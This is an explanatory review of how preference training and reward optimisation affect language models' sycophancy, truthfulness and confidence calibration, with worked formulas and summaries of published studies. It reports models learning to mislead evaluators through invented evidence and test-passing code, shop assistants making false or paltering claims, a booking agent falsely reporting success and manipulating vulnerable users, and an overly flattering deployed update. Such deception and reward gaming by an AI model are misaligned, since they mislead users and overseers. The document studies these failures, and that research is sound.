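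| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (word pieces) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

With the penalty, the model gave shorter answers, as intended, but it also became more confident and much less accurate on trivia. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and the researchers detected no change in its sycophancy. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes.

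Lamparth and colleagues attribute this to optimisation pressure shifting from length to confidence. A length penalty discourages hedges because they add words, and the reward model already favours answers without them. This fits the rise in confidence well, although the rise is only four points. The 15-point loss on trivia may have a further cause, such as shorter answers giving the model less room to work out the right one.

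Ordinary tests of reward models would miss such a shift because they score a fixed collection of answers, while training moves the policy towards answers that may be rare in that collection. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the fixed collection can always distinguish a correction that removes the problem from one that moves it elsewhere, even if the evaluators know the true quality of every answer in it. The outcome also depends on the policy's starting point. Distinguishing the two cases requires optimising a policy against the corrected reward, then measuring both the quality of its answers and the other features that might have changed. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none was reported in enough detail to distinguish the two cases.

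They also retested a published length correction that had looked successful. Across answers to many prompts, it cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. But with the correction, the four newer reward models gave shorter answers higher rewards when comparing answers to the same prompt, which is the comparison used in optimisation. The direction-removal method did better in similar tests, which used the reward model to select the highest-scoring of 64 drafts. It improved the quality of the selected answers for four of the five reward models, but lowered it for AllenAI-Llama-8B.

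### How optimisation reweights answers

Optimisation can enlarge a bias even when nobody has tried to correct anything. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this happens. They use β for the strength of optimisation, which is one divided by the price of drift that the same letter stood for earlier. A larger β now means more pressure towards high scores. For a single prompt, training maximises

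Σ π(y) r(y) − (1/β) Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

over all possible policies π. Since r(y) equals (1/β) ln e^(βr(y)), the two sums combine into

−(1/β) Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / (π₀(y)e^(βr(y))) )

Dividing π₀(y)e^(βr(y)) by its total Z turns it into a probability distribution, π*. The expression then equals (ln Z)/β minus 1/β times the divergence of π from π*. The first part is constant, and a divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best policy is therefore the one that DPO builds on, written with the new β:

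π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(βr(y)) / Z

For two answers, the odds of A against B change by a factor of e^(β(r(A) − r(B))).

Suppose the base policy repeats the Einstein myth 20% of the time and gives the true answer otherwise. The odds of the myth are then 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If 60% of raters prefer the myth, its reward is ln 1.5 higher than the true answer's, and optimisation multiplies the odds by 1.5^β. At β = 1 the odds become 0.375, a probability of 27%. At β = 5 they become 0.25 × 7.59, or 1.90, a probability of about 65%. If 60% of raters prefer the true answer instead, optimisation divides the odds of the myth by 1.5^β.

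| Optimisation strength β | Myth rate if 60% of raters prefer the myth | Myth rate if 60% prefer the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base policy) | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 14% |
| 5 | 65% | 3% |
| 10 | 94% | 0.4% |

Training pushes the policy towards whichever answer most raters prefer. The two columns differ only in which answer 60% of raters chose, but the myth spreads in one and nearly disappears in the other. At high β, the policy becomes far more one-sided than the raters. A policy that started at 50% would reach 60% at β = 1, matching the raters, and 88% at β = 5.

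### What decides the direction

A real prompt has many possible answers, and agreeing answers may score well or badly for other reasons. Shapira and colleagues therefore prove a general version. Let g(y) measure any behaviour, such as 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Then

average of g under π* − average of g under π₀ = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

The covariance, taken over the base policy's answers, is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. In words, optimisation increases a behaviour exactly when the base policy's answers that show it tend to have larger reward weights e^(βr). For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the change equals

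p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the base policy's rate of the behaviour, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of answers with and without it. In the Einstein example at β = 1, with the true answer's reward set to zero, this gives 0.2 × 0.8 × (1.5 − 1)/1.1. The result is 0.073, the rise from 20% to 27%.

The factor p(1 − p) is small when the base policy almost always gives the same answer. If the base policy repeated the myth only 1% of the time, the rate at β = 5 would be about 7% instead of 65%. A model that already answers a question reliably, whatever the user seems to believe, is therefore partly protected from biased raters.

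When optimisation is weak, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so the condition reduces to the mean-gap condition, under which sycophancy rises if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters correctly, the gap in average reward equals the average of the log-odds ln(P/(1 − P)), where P is the probability that a rater prefers an agreeing answer to a correcting one.

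The average log-odds can favour corrections even when raters choose agreement more often. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so servile that it loses 99% of the time. Raters choose agreement in about 54% of these comparisons, but the average log-odds is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so very weak optimisation slightly reduces agreement. Stronger optimisation removes the servile answers and makes the other agreeing answers more common. From a base rate of 20%, agreement reaches 25% at β = 1 and 63% at β = 5. Conversely, a few corrections with very high scores can make strong optimisation reduce agreement even when agreeing answers have the higher average score. A developer who compared only average scores could get the direction wrong in either case.

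Some systems use the reward model without any further training. In best-of-N sampling, the base policy writes N drafts and the system returns the one with the highest score. The change in behaviour is then

N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than the draft in question. This assumes that drafts never tie. With only two possible answers, it's easier to count directly. If the myth has the higher score, the system returns it whenever at least one draft contains it, which has probability 1 − 0.8^N. That is 59% with four drafts and 97% with sixteen. The size of the reward gap makes no difference, so a reward model that exactly matched a 51% majority would have the same effect as one that matched a 99% majority.

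### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues measured how often rewards favour agreement in practice, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar for three reward models ranging from 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

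They then applied best-of-N sampling to a different model. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward had favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. This would be nearly guaranteed mathematically if the same answers were used for both measurements, but here the reward's preference for or against agreement carried over from one model's answers to another's. The researchers also compared a public model before and after RLHF and found it more sycophantic afterwards, though that is only one pair of models.

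Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups of answers behind the 30–40% estimate may differ in style as well as in agreement, because they used different instructions to produce each group. For the agreeing answers, they told the model not to acknowledge that the user could be wrong. If this made those answers blunter, the bias against hedging could explain part of their advantage.

In these results, whether RLHF makes a model more or less sycophantic depends on the bias in the comparisons, so they don't support the broader claim that RLHF always makes models sycophantic. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models, draws the same conclusion. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because someone who holds a mistaken belief may prefer an answer that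 agrees with it. This is consistent with the earlier finding that Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement with invalid moral and interpersonal claims far more than hired annotators did, but those datasets differ in other ways too.

### A penalty for agreement

The same mathematics gives a correction. Shapira and colleagues look for the policy closest to the ordinary RLHF result that is no more sycophantic than the base policy. They show that training reaches it after subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that endorses a false belief:

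λ = max{0, (1/β) ln(m₁/m₀)}

In the Einstein example, with a user who believes the myth, m₁/m₀ is 1.5^β, so λ is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The penalty cancels the raters' bias, and the myth rate returns to 20%. It goes no lower because the penalty is designed only to prevent an increase. Where optimisation would already reduce agreement, the penalty is zero.

Shapira and colleagues haven't trained a model with this penalty. They cite earlier experiments by Papadatos and Freedman, in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. No one has tested whether the more precise penalty preserves more of the benefits of RLHF.

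Using the penalty would also require a reliable way to detect agreement during training. Users often imply their beliefs without stating them, and a policy can learn to exploit a detector's mistakes just as it exploits a reward model's. The penalty applies only when the user's belief is false, so developers would also need to know which beliefs are false. If they knew that for most prompts, they could reward correct answers directly. The results of *Reward Bias Substitution* also suggest that a penalty on agreement might strengthen some other bias.

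### What the derivation leaves out

The formulas assume unlimited preference data, a reward model flexible enough to fit it, and training that reaches the exact optimum. Strong optimisation is likely to find answers unlike any that raters saw. A real reward model is unreliable on such answers, so a policy can go wrong even where raters have no bias. Real training also usually stops before the optimum, which may leave a smaller bias than the formulas predict.

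The derivation also treats each prompt separately, but in a real model an update made for one prompt changes the answers to others. The covariance formula therefore can't capture the spillover that Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn of, in which training a model to agree when agreement is reasonable could make it agree more in general.

The 65% in the worked example is not a forecast for any product. β has meaning only relative to the scale of the rewards. As Lamparth and colleagues note, doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β. Outsiders rarely know either number for a commercial model. Such models may also receive rewards for correctness, which change the reward gap. In the Einstein example, an extra reward of 0.41 for the true answer would cancel the raters' preference for the myth, and with any larger reward, optimisation would make the myth less likely.

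## Whether preference training makes models less truthful

Comparisons of models before and after preference training give mixed results, as expected if raters' choices determine whether optimisation makes false answers more or less common. OpenAI's first large test found an improvement. Academic experiments have mostly found either a decline or no gain in accuracy while wrong answers became more convincing, but one of the best known of these experiments had serious flaws. Differences in how much of the evidence the raters, or whatever stood in for them, could see explain much of the disagreement.

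### InstructGPT's gains

Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that tend to draw out popular misconceptions. Human raters judged InstructGPT's answers both truthful and informative about twice as often as those of GPT-3, the model it started from. Ouyang and colleagues also describe the gains as "small but significant", so the doubling presumably began from a low rate. The benchmark's creators had picked some questions because GPT-3 got them wrong, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but InstructGPT's lead was only a couple of percentage points smaller on the remaining questions.

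Ouyang and colleagues also looked at tasks such as summarising a supplied text, where the answer should contain only information from the source. GPT-3 made something up in 41% of these answers and InstructGPT in 21%. The smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, was an exception to the general improvement, scoring slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 of the same size.

OpenAI's instructions may have helped, because they told contractors to reward answers that admit uncertainty. When a prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" if they were unsure, InstructGPT tended to give true but uninformative replies, while GPT-3 was more prone to confident falsehoods. But InstructGPT could hedge too much. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin, it wrote that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the reward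 model had learned the contractors' preference for hedging. The public reward models that Fein and colleagues tested years later were biased against hedging instead, so that bias isn't an inevitable result of asking people to compare answers.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the rankings. Some of the improvement may have come from the answers that contractors wrote for supervised fine-tuning, or from learning to respond to a question with an answer.

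### A fall on the same benchmark

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, also used TruthfulQA and got the opposite result. They trained four small open models, three Pythia models and Llama-7B, on about 100,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public hh-rlhf dataset. They first used supervised learning to fine-tune each model on the answers crowdworkers had chosen, then trained one copy by reinforcement learning and another by DPO. They tested the models at every stage.

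Accuracy fell by an average of 25% across the four models and both methods. The drop is apparently relative, since the same summary reports a 150% rise in a score that can't exceed 1. A model that initially answered 40% of questions correctly would therefore end at about 30%.

Most of the fall came from supervised fine-tuning, before either method had trained on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. The preference data may still be partly responsible, because the fine-tuning answers came from the same dataset. People wrote InstructGPT's fine-tuning answers, whereas a language model wrote the ones in hh-rlhf and crowdworkers only picked the better of two. Fine-tuning on the hh-rlhf answers teaches a model to imitate them, including their errors.

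Li and colleagues also estimated how much each training example contributed to the change. For the largest Pythia model, a few examples seem to have caused most of the effect of supervised fine-tuning on truthfulness. If the estimate is right, a developer might undo much of the damage by removing those examples. Li and colleagues suggest this but didn't retrain a model to check.

The tests differed too. Li and colleagues showed each model four or five possible answers and asked it to repeat the correct one, whereas OpenAI had people judge free-form answers. The untrained models repeated one of the options between 92% and 100% of the time. Li and colleagues don't report this figure for the trained models, so some of the fall could come from a change in how well the models followed the format.

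Two of their other results show how much the form of a test can matter. The models agreed with stereotypes about groups of people less than 40% of the time before training and more than 80% afterwards, which Li and colleagues attribute to sycophancy. The models also got better at recognising immoral actions, missing about 57% before training and about 40% afterwards. But every action in that test was immoral, so "yes, this is wrong" was always the correct reply. Training that only made the models more likely to say yes would have moved both results in the directions they found.

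Model size may explain some of the conflict with OpenAI's result. Li and colleagues tested four models with between 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and the one InstructGPT model that became less truthful was also small. They expect larger models to behave like theirs because earlier research found that size alone doesn't make a model more trustworthy. That finding is a weak reason to expect training to have the same effect on larger models, since OpenAI's larger models became more truthful.

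### More convincing, but no more correct

An accuracy score doesn't show whether people can recognise the wrong answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured both accuracy and people's ability to judge it. The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each.

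The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program in Python, and had them judge answers to 250 questions from each set. Readers had the passage and three minutes per question. Programmers had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and nobody knew whether an answer came from the model before or after preference training.

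For the passages, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of arguments about such passages and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This rule stood in for human raters, who had mostly relied on a few simple tests in a pilot study.

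| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval, the share of answers that evaluators thought correct, rose in all three cases, while the share that were actually correct barely changed. The last two columns give the false positive rate for questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. It rose by 24.1 points in the first row and 18.3 in the last. After training, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of all answers in the first case, which is worse than chance.

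Evaluators tried at least as hard when judging the trained model's work. They used their full three minutes on the passages whichever model had written the answer, and spent slightly longer on its programs than on those written before training. Most evaluators also got worse at judging, so a few gullible people can't account for the result.

The passage model invented evidence both before and after training, but afterward the inventions were more plausible and the arguments less likely to contain contradictions. One argument included made-up economic statistics, which an evaluator cited as the reason for agreeing. The programs became harder to read and more likely to pass the tests that evaluators wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test its evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the official tests, while the earlier version's program passed 58.3% of them.

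Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness. These models got more answers right, and when they were wrong, they misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

### The missing story

In the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that much of the passage experiment couldn't have worked as readers had assumed. They had set out to extend the research, and went through the code after their retrained models suspiciously chose the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

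The reward models received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but not the passage. They could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The model being trained received only the beginning of each passage, because the code cut its input to about 480 tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged that 86–88% of the questions had become unanswerable. Without the relevant text, a model can do little better than guess, and it can earn more reward only by arguing more persuasively.

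They then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena type of reward, but gave the full passage to both the reward model and the model in training. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had the model reason in writing before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

Because several things had changed at once, Chandna and colleagues ran another version that kept the new model and written reasoning but left out the missing passage again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the passage was clearly necessary for the gain. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. They count this as the disappearance of reward hacking, yet their summary blames the original reward hacking entirely on the missing passage. If it disappeared while the passage was still missing, the older model or the lack of written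 reasoning must have contributed. A reward that rises while accuracy stays near chance would also still count as reward hacking under the definition given earlier.

The original authors replied that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model. They argued that people with little time can't check a long text for every answer, and that judges in earlier experiments hadn't seen the whole text either. They said that common training software also truncates text, and that many companies can't afford to train on long inputs as the largest laboratories can. They still say the misleading behaviour was unintended, though they accept that intent is a matter of degree.

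The reply is reasonable about hurried raters, but it doesn't resolve the problem with the finding on accuracy. The study's human evaluators had the passage in front of them, so the reward model had less information than the people it stood in for. Rater time pressure also doesn't explain why the model being trained couldn't read the passage. The paper mentioned neither restriction, and readers took it as evidence about ordinary RLHF. The passage experiment is now very weak evidence that preference training fails to improve accuracy.

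The results from human evaluators are harder to dismiss. People accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, and Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat that part of the research. They also retrained only one of the three setups, partly because each run occupied eight expensive processors for about three days. In the programming task, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that are hard to read. This flaw is milder, but nobody has tested how much of the programming result it explains. The experiment still shows that a model can learn to mislead careful people when its reward can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, though it doesn't show how often normal training has this effect.

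### Measuring indifference to truth

A model that starts making false claims may have learned something false, or it may have stopped reporting what it learned. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these two possibilities in *Machine Bullshit*. They take the word "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced without regard for its truth.

Their Bullshit Index compares what a model tells users with its own internal estimates. For each statement, p is the probability the model gives to the statement being true when it answers a separate multiple-choice question. The claim y is 1 if the model tells the user that the statement is true and 0 if it says the statement is false. The index is

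BI = 1 − |r|, where r = (μ₁ − μ₀) √(q(1 − q)) / σ

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the averages of p over the statements the model presents as true and as false, respectively, σ is the standard deviation of p, and q is the share of statements it presents as true. The quantity r is an ordinary correlation in which one variable takes only two values.

Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it asserts the two likely statements and denies the others, r is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it asserts the 0.9 and 0.2 statements and denies the other two, the index is 0.86, because its claims have little to do with its estimates. If it asserts the two unlikely statements and denies the likely ones, r is −0.99 and the index is again 0.01. A low index can therefore come from consistent lying, in which case r is negative.

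Liang and colleagues applied this to a simulated shop, where an assistant helps a customer choose among three products. The assistant can see a table of the products' features, while the customer sees only the prices. The customer asks for a particular feature, such as an 8K screen. The researchers controlled the table's entry for that feature on the cheapest product, then had another language model classify the assistant's claims. The table below shows how often the assistant claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

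| What the assistant's table showed | Llama-3-8B before | Llama-3-8B after | Llama-2-7B before | Llama-2-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| Feature unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

After training, the assistants usually told customers that the product had the features they wanted, regardless of what the table showed. For Llama-3-8B, unsupported claims about unknown features rose from 20.9% to 84.5%, and claims that contradicted the table rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

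The models' internal estimates changed much less than their claims, and the index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had become uncommitted to reporting the facts, more than confused about them. In the terms used earlier, the models became less truthful because they had become less honest. Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern when a prompt gave a model a reason to misstate something it otherwise got right.

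However, the index partly measures the same thing as the table, because a strong tendency to say yes raises it even if the model's estimates don't change. In the example with four statements, a model with the same estimates that asserted everything except the least likely statement would score 0.35. If it asserted all four, the index would be undefined, because there would be no denied statements to compare with.

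Many of the misleading answers contained nothing false. Liang and colleagues also counted paltering, the use of true statements to give a false impression, such as praising a fund's past returns while leaving out its risks. After training, paltering was 57.8 points more common in the shop. It was also more damaging than before, and harmed purchase decisions more than unsupported claims did. A measure of factual precision would not detect paltering, because every claim in such an answer could be true.

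### How far the shop result extends

The size of these effects depends heavily on how the models were rewarded. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), by much the same team, describes the training. The comparisons came from a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, which played a customer and chose the better of two conversations before finding out whether the product met its needs. This simulated customer couldn't see the product's features and hadn't received the product, so it could not penalise a false promise, and the setup came close to rewarding good news directly.

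Real people later tried the trained shop assistant, and it misled them too. They rated their satisfaction at 3.74 out of 5 right after the conversation and at 2.65 once they knew whether the product met the requirement. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64%.

However, people gave almost the same immediate rating, 3.69, to an assistant that was trained using feedback given after the outcome was known and that misled them much less. About 100 people tried each assistant, so the study could have missed a modest preference, but there is no sign that people were much happier with the misleading assistant at the time. Real customers might therefore have rewarded a model less for misleading them than the simulated customer did.

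The effects were also much smaller outside the shop, so the models seem to have learned mostly about that one narrow task. After the same training, Llama-3-8B's average score on a collection of tests for made-up information went from 0.44 to 0.43, and its score on a sycophancy test worsened from 0.685 to 0.700. On a new benchmark with 100 other kinds of assistant, paltering and three related behaviors each became roughly 8 to 10 points more common, compared with 27 to 58 points in the shop.

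The AI judge is another source of uncertainty. The people whom Liang and colleagues asked to label the rhetorical habits hardly agreed with one another. The judge matched the majority view 70% to 90% of the time, and always matched it when at least 80% of people agreed. It is much easier to judge whether an assistant claimed that a television has an 8K screen than whether its rhetoric is empty, so the figures in the table are probably more reliable than the counts of paltering. Both models are small and old by current standards, and they were trained only for immediate customer satisfaction, whereas commercial developers combine several rewards.

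### When users supply the feedback

An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, shows what can happen when the balance among those rewards shifts. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users and, according to OpenAI, also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Two days later the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on April 28 it began restoring the previous version. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

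The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the model had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

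OpenAI's checks before release didn't catch the problem. The new version did well in standard evaluations and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check for sycophancy and went with the users' response. OpenAI used its tests for made-up information and deception mostly to track progress, and they couldn't directly block a release. The company has since said that it will treat such problems as reasons to hold a model back.

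This is good evidence that user approval can make a widely used model behave worse, but weaker evidence about truthfulness. Urging someone to quit a job on impulse is bad advice but not necessarily a false statement. OpenAI published no figures on how often the model endorsed false beliefs. The update also combined several changes, and the company called its explanation an early assessment.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already studied similar feedback in simulations, repeatedly training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly to news of an error. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to tell them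 that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip.

In another setting, users asked for support with problems such as drug use, and the researchers varied how many would reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% would, the model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and encouraged them, while giving the others sensible advice. This kind of change is hard to see in an average. If a model began misleading 2% of its users every time and no one else, its overall rate of misleading answers would rise by just two percentage points. Williams and colleagues found that standard tests of sycophancy often failed to flag their manipulative models.

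The researchers designed the simulated users to be exploitable, and acknowledge that some of their scenarios are unrealistic. The results show what a model can learn if some users reward deception, but they don't show how many real users do.

Unlike paid raters, users often have a stake in the answer, as Chatbot Arena voters do. Developers also can't give users guidelines, whereas they can instruct paid raters to look things up and to reward admissions of uncertainty. Chandna and colleagues, who stress this difference, accept that optimising for user feedback has led to misleading behaviour in real products. They doubt only that the passage experiment shows much about training on paid raters' judgements.

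Paying raters doesn't solve the problem by itself. Paid crowdworkers supplied the comparisons in hh-rlhf, and Li and colleagues found that truthfulness fell after training on them. Users, unlike raters, eventually find out whether the ticket exists, though usually after they have clicked the button.

### When truthfulness falls and when it rises

The largest declines occurred where the model had information that its judge lacked and where good news earned approval. The simulated customer couldn't see the features, and the traveller couldn't see the error message. This fits the covariance condition derived earlier, because false answers tended to earn higher rewards. The same could happen with a doctor's patient or a bank's customer, who depend on an adviser for facts they can't see.

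Truthfulness rose where the judge had the relevant evidence, or where the raters' instructions favoured caution. The repaired passage experiment is especially informative because its reward model had learned from general preferences rather than an answer key. Once the reward model had access to the passage, training against it raised accuracy by 23 points, although the newer model and written reasoning may have contributed. General human preferences seem to favour correctness enough to improve a model when the correct answer is visible.

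The effect of preference training also depends on how truthful the model was beforehand. GPT-3 often repeated misconceptions and sometimes didn't answer the question at all, so InstructGPT had plenty of room to improve. The shop assistants began as chat models that mostly reported the table correctly, so they had more accuracy to lose.

These experiments therefore don't show that preference training makes models less truthful in general, and InstructGPT's gains don't show that it makes them more truthful in general. The most useful experiment would measure truthfulness before and after each stage of training in a recent large model, which none of these did. Companies could run it with models they already have. It would need to include questions whose answers raters couldn't check and report results separately for different kinds of users, because an average over easy questions could improve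 while the model misled the people least able to notice.

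## Stated confidence and the choice to abstain

A model that lacks the answer to a question can avoid misleading people by attaching a low confidence to its response or by abstaining, which means declining to answer or responding "I don't know". To do either, the model needs a usable estimate of whether it is right and training that rewards it for reporting that estimate.

### Measuring calibration

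To measure calibration, researchers collect many answers, each with a confidence, and sort them into bins by confidence. They then compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. Here is an invented example with 1,000 answers.

| Average confidence in the bin | Answers | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 200 | 60% | 5 points too low |
| 75% | 300 | 60% | 15 points too high |
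| 95% | 500 | 80% | 15 points too high |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the gaps and weights each bin by its number of answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy − confidence|

In the example, this is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.5 × 15, or 13 points, which researchers usually write as 0.13. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) uses ten bins with equal numbers of answers.

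ECE can be misleading because it doesn't measure whether a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. If a model states 95% confidence in every answer and training raises its accuracy from 50% to 70%, its ECE falls from 0.45 to 0.25, although its confidence still doesn't indicate which answers to doubt. A model that is right half the time can even get a perfect ECE by stating 50% confidence every time. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 when confidence is unrelated to whether the answer is right, and 1 when every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one.

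### Probabilities inside the model and confidence in words

A language model's "confidence" can mean the probability it gives to the exact wording of an answer or the probability it gives to that answer being correct. The first is the product of the probabilities the model computes for each word. It works well as a measure of confidence when the answer is a single letter in a multiple-choice test, but badly for longer answers, because the same correct answer can have many wordings that share the probability between them. Xie and colleagues avoid this problem by asking the model whether its answer is correct and comparing the probabilities it gives to "Yes" and "No".

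Users of a chat product rarely see these numbers. Instead, they see a phrase such as "I'm about 90% sure", which the model generates like any other text and which can be just as wrong.

The two kinds of confidence can differ considerably. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured both for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on five sets of mathematics problems. Confidence taken from the model's word probabilities had an ECE of 0.311 and an AUROC of 0.796, while the percentages it wrote had an ECE of 0.435 and an AUROC of 0.609. The word probabilities therefore contained information about the model's mistakes that the written percentages mostly lacked.

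### What training does to confidence

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave the best-known early example of post-training harming calibration. On multiple-choice exam questions, the pretrained model's probabilities closely matched how often its answers were right, but the match was much worse after post-training. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, cite the report as evidence that models trained by reinforcement learning are overconfident. GPT-4's post-training combined several steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference feedback.

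Xie and colleagues explain the pattern by what each kind of training optimises. Suppose a model can't tell apart a group of questions, and answer A is right for 60% of them and answer B for the rest. Let q be the probability it gives to A. Next-word training on correct answers minimises

−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 0.6, so the model's probability matches its accuracy. A reward of 1 for each correct answer has an average of

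0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

which keeps rising until q = 1. The policy that earns the most reward always answers A, and gives 100% probability to an answer that is right 60% of the time. A drift penalty stops training short of that point. In the notation of Shapira and colleagues, where β is the strength of optimisation, a policy that starts at 60% ends at 80% when β is 5 and at 92% when β is 10.

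Likelihood training has its own limits, since it produces calibration only when the training text is accurate and resembles the questions people ask.

The reward in this calculation comes from a correctness check, not from human preference. Ma and colleagues observed the effect when they trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with a reward for correct final answers. They used GRPO, a common algorithm that generates several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The model's average confidence, taken from word probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. In the bins where confidence exceeded accuracy, the average gap grew from 0.312 to 0.362.

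Overall ECE fell at the same time, from 0.311 to 0.248, because accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%. The model's written percentages also became less overconfident on average. But their AUROC dropped from 0.609 to 0.532, barely better than chance, so they would have given a user almost no help in spotting wrong answers.

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, found a similar decline while training two other mathematics models. They trace it to GRPO giving every right answer to a question the same credit, however confident the model was. Their alternative puts the most weight on right answers with low confidence and wrong answers with high confidence. For the larger model, it raised the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one from 0.54 to 0.79 on one set of competition problems, and accuracy was about as good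 as under GRPO.

Reinforcement learning doesn't have to cause overconfidence. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained a model to predict whether switching off a gene would strongly affect cells, and rewarded it according to the probability it had given to the actual outcome. The training algorithms PPO and RLOO produced well-calibrated predictions, with an expected calibration error of 0.04 or less, compared with 0.29 for standard GRPO.

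The overconfidence came from one step in GRPO, which divides each score by the spread of scores in its group. When most predictions are high and the event doesn't happen, the scores are widely spread, so the division shrinks the penalty that should have corrected the overconfidence. Without that step, GRPO was as well calibrated as the others. Accuracy was 67% or 68% in every case, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem.

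Wang and colleagues had also left out the division, and calibration still got worse. The two results are compatible, because a model rewarded only for correctness gets no reward for expressing uncertainty, whatever the algorithm.

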